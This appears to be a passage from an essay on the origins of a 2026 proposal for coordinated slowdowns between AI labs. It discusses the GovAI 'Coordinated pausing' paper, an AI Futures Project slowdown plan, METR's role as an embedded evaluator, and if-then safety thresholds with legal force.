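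The closest early match is *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 GovAI paper by Alaga and Schuett. It proposed that labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If one lab's model failed, that lab would pause some of its work and notify the others, which would pause related work too. They would all resume only after adequate safeguards were in place. The paper also identified competition law as an obstacle. The proposal resembles Amodei's plan for coordination between labs, but any group designing such a plan would soon encounter competition law, and there is no clear evidence that he or the organisers of the July statement drew on the paper.

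The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a more recent possible source. It published a plan for an international slowdown shortly before the July statement. A week after the statement, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested American rules in *How to pace the US frontier*, arguing that it may be better to start in the United States and expand to other countries later.

METR's role was clearer. Amodei cited its investigation when he described the Hugging Face attack, and he named it as an example of an embedded evaluator. His November principles also include safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing its models. These would be if-then commitments with the force of law, close to what ARC Evals had hoped governments would eventually adopt. Anthropic had weakened its own version in February because rivals might not follow, and a law would remove that excuse.

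The attack and the speed of automated research would probably have led lab leaders to call for a slowdown even without the 2023 papers. But without METR, Amodei would have had a harder time naming anyone who could verify that the labs were slowing down.
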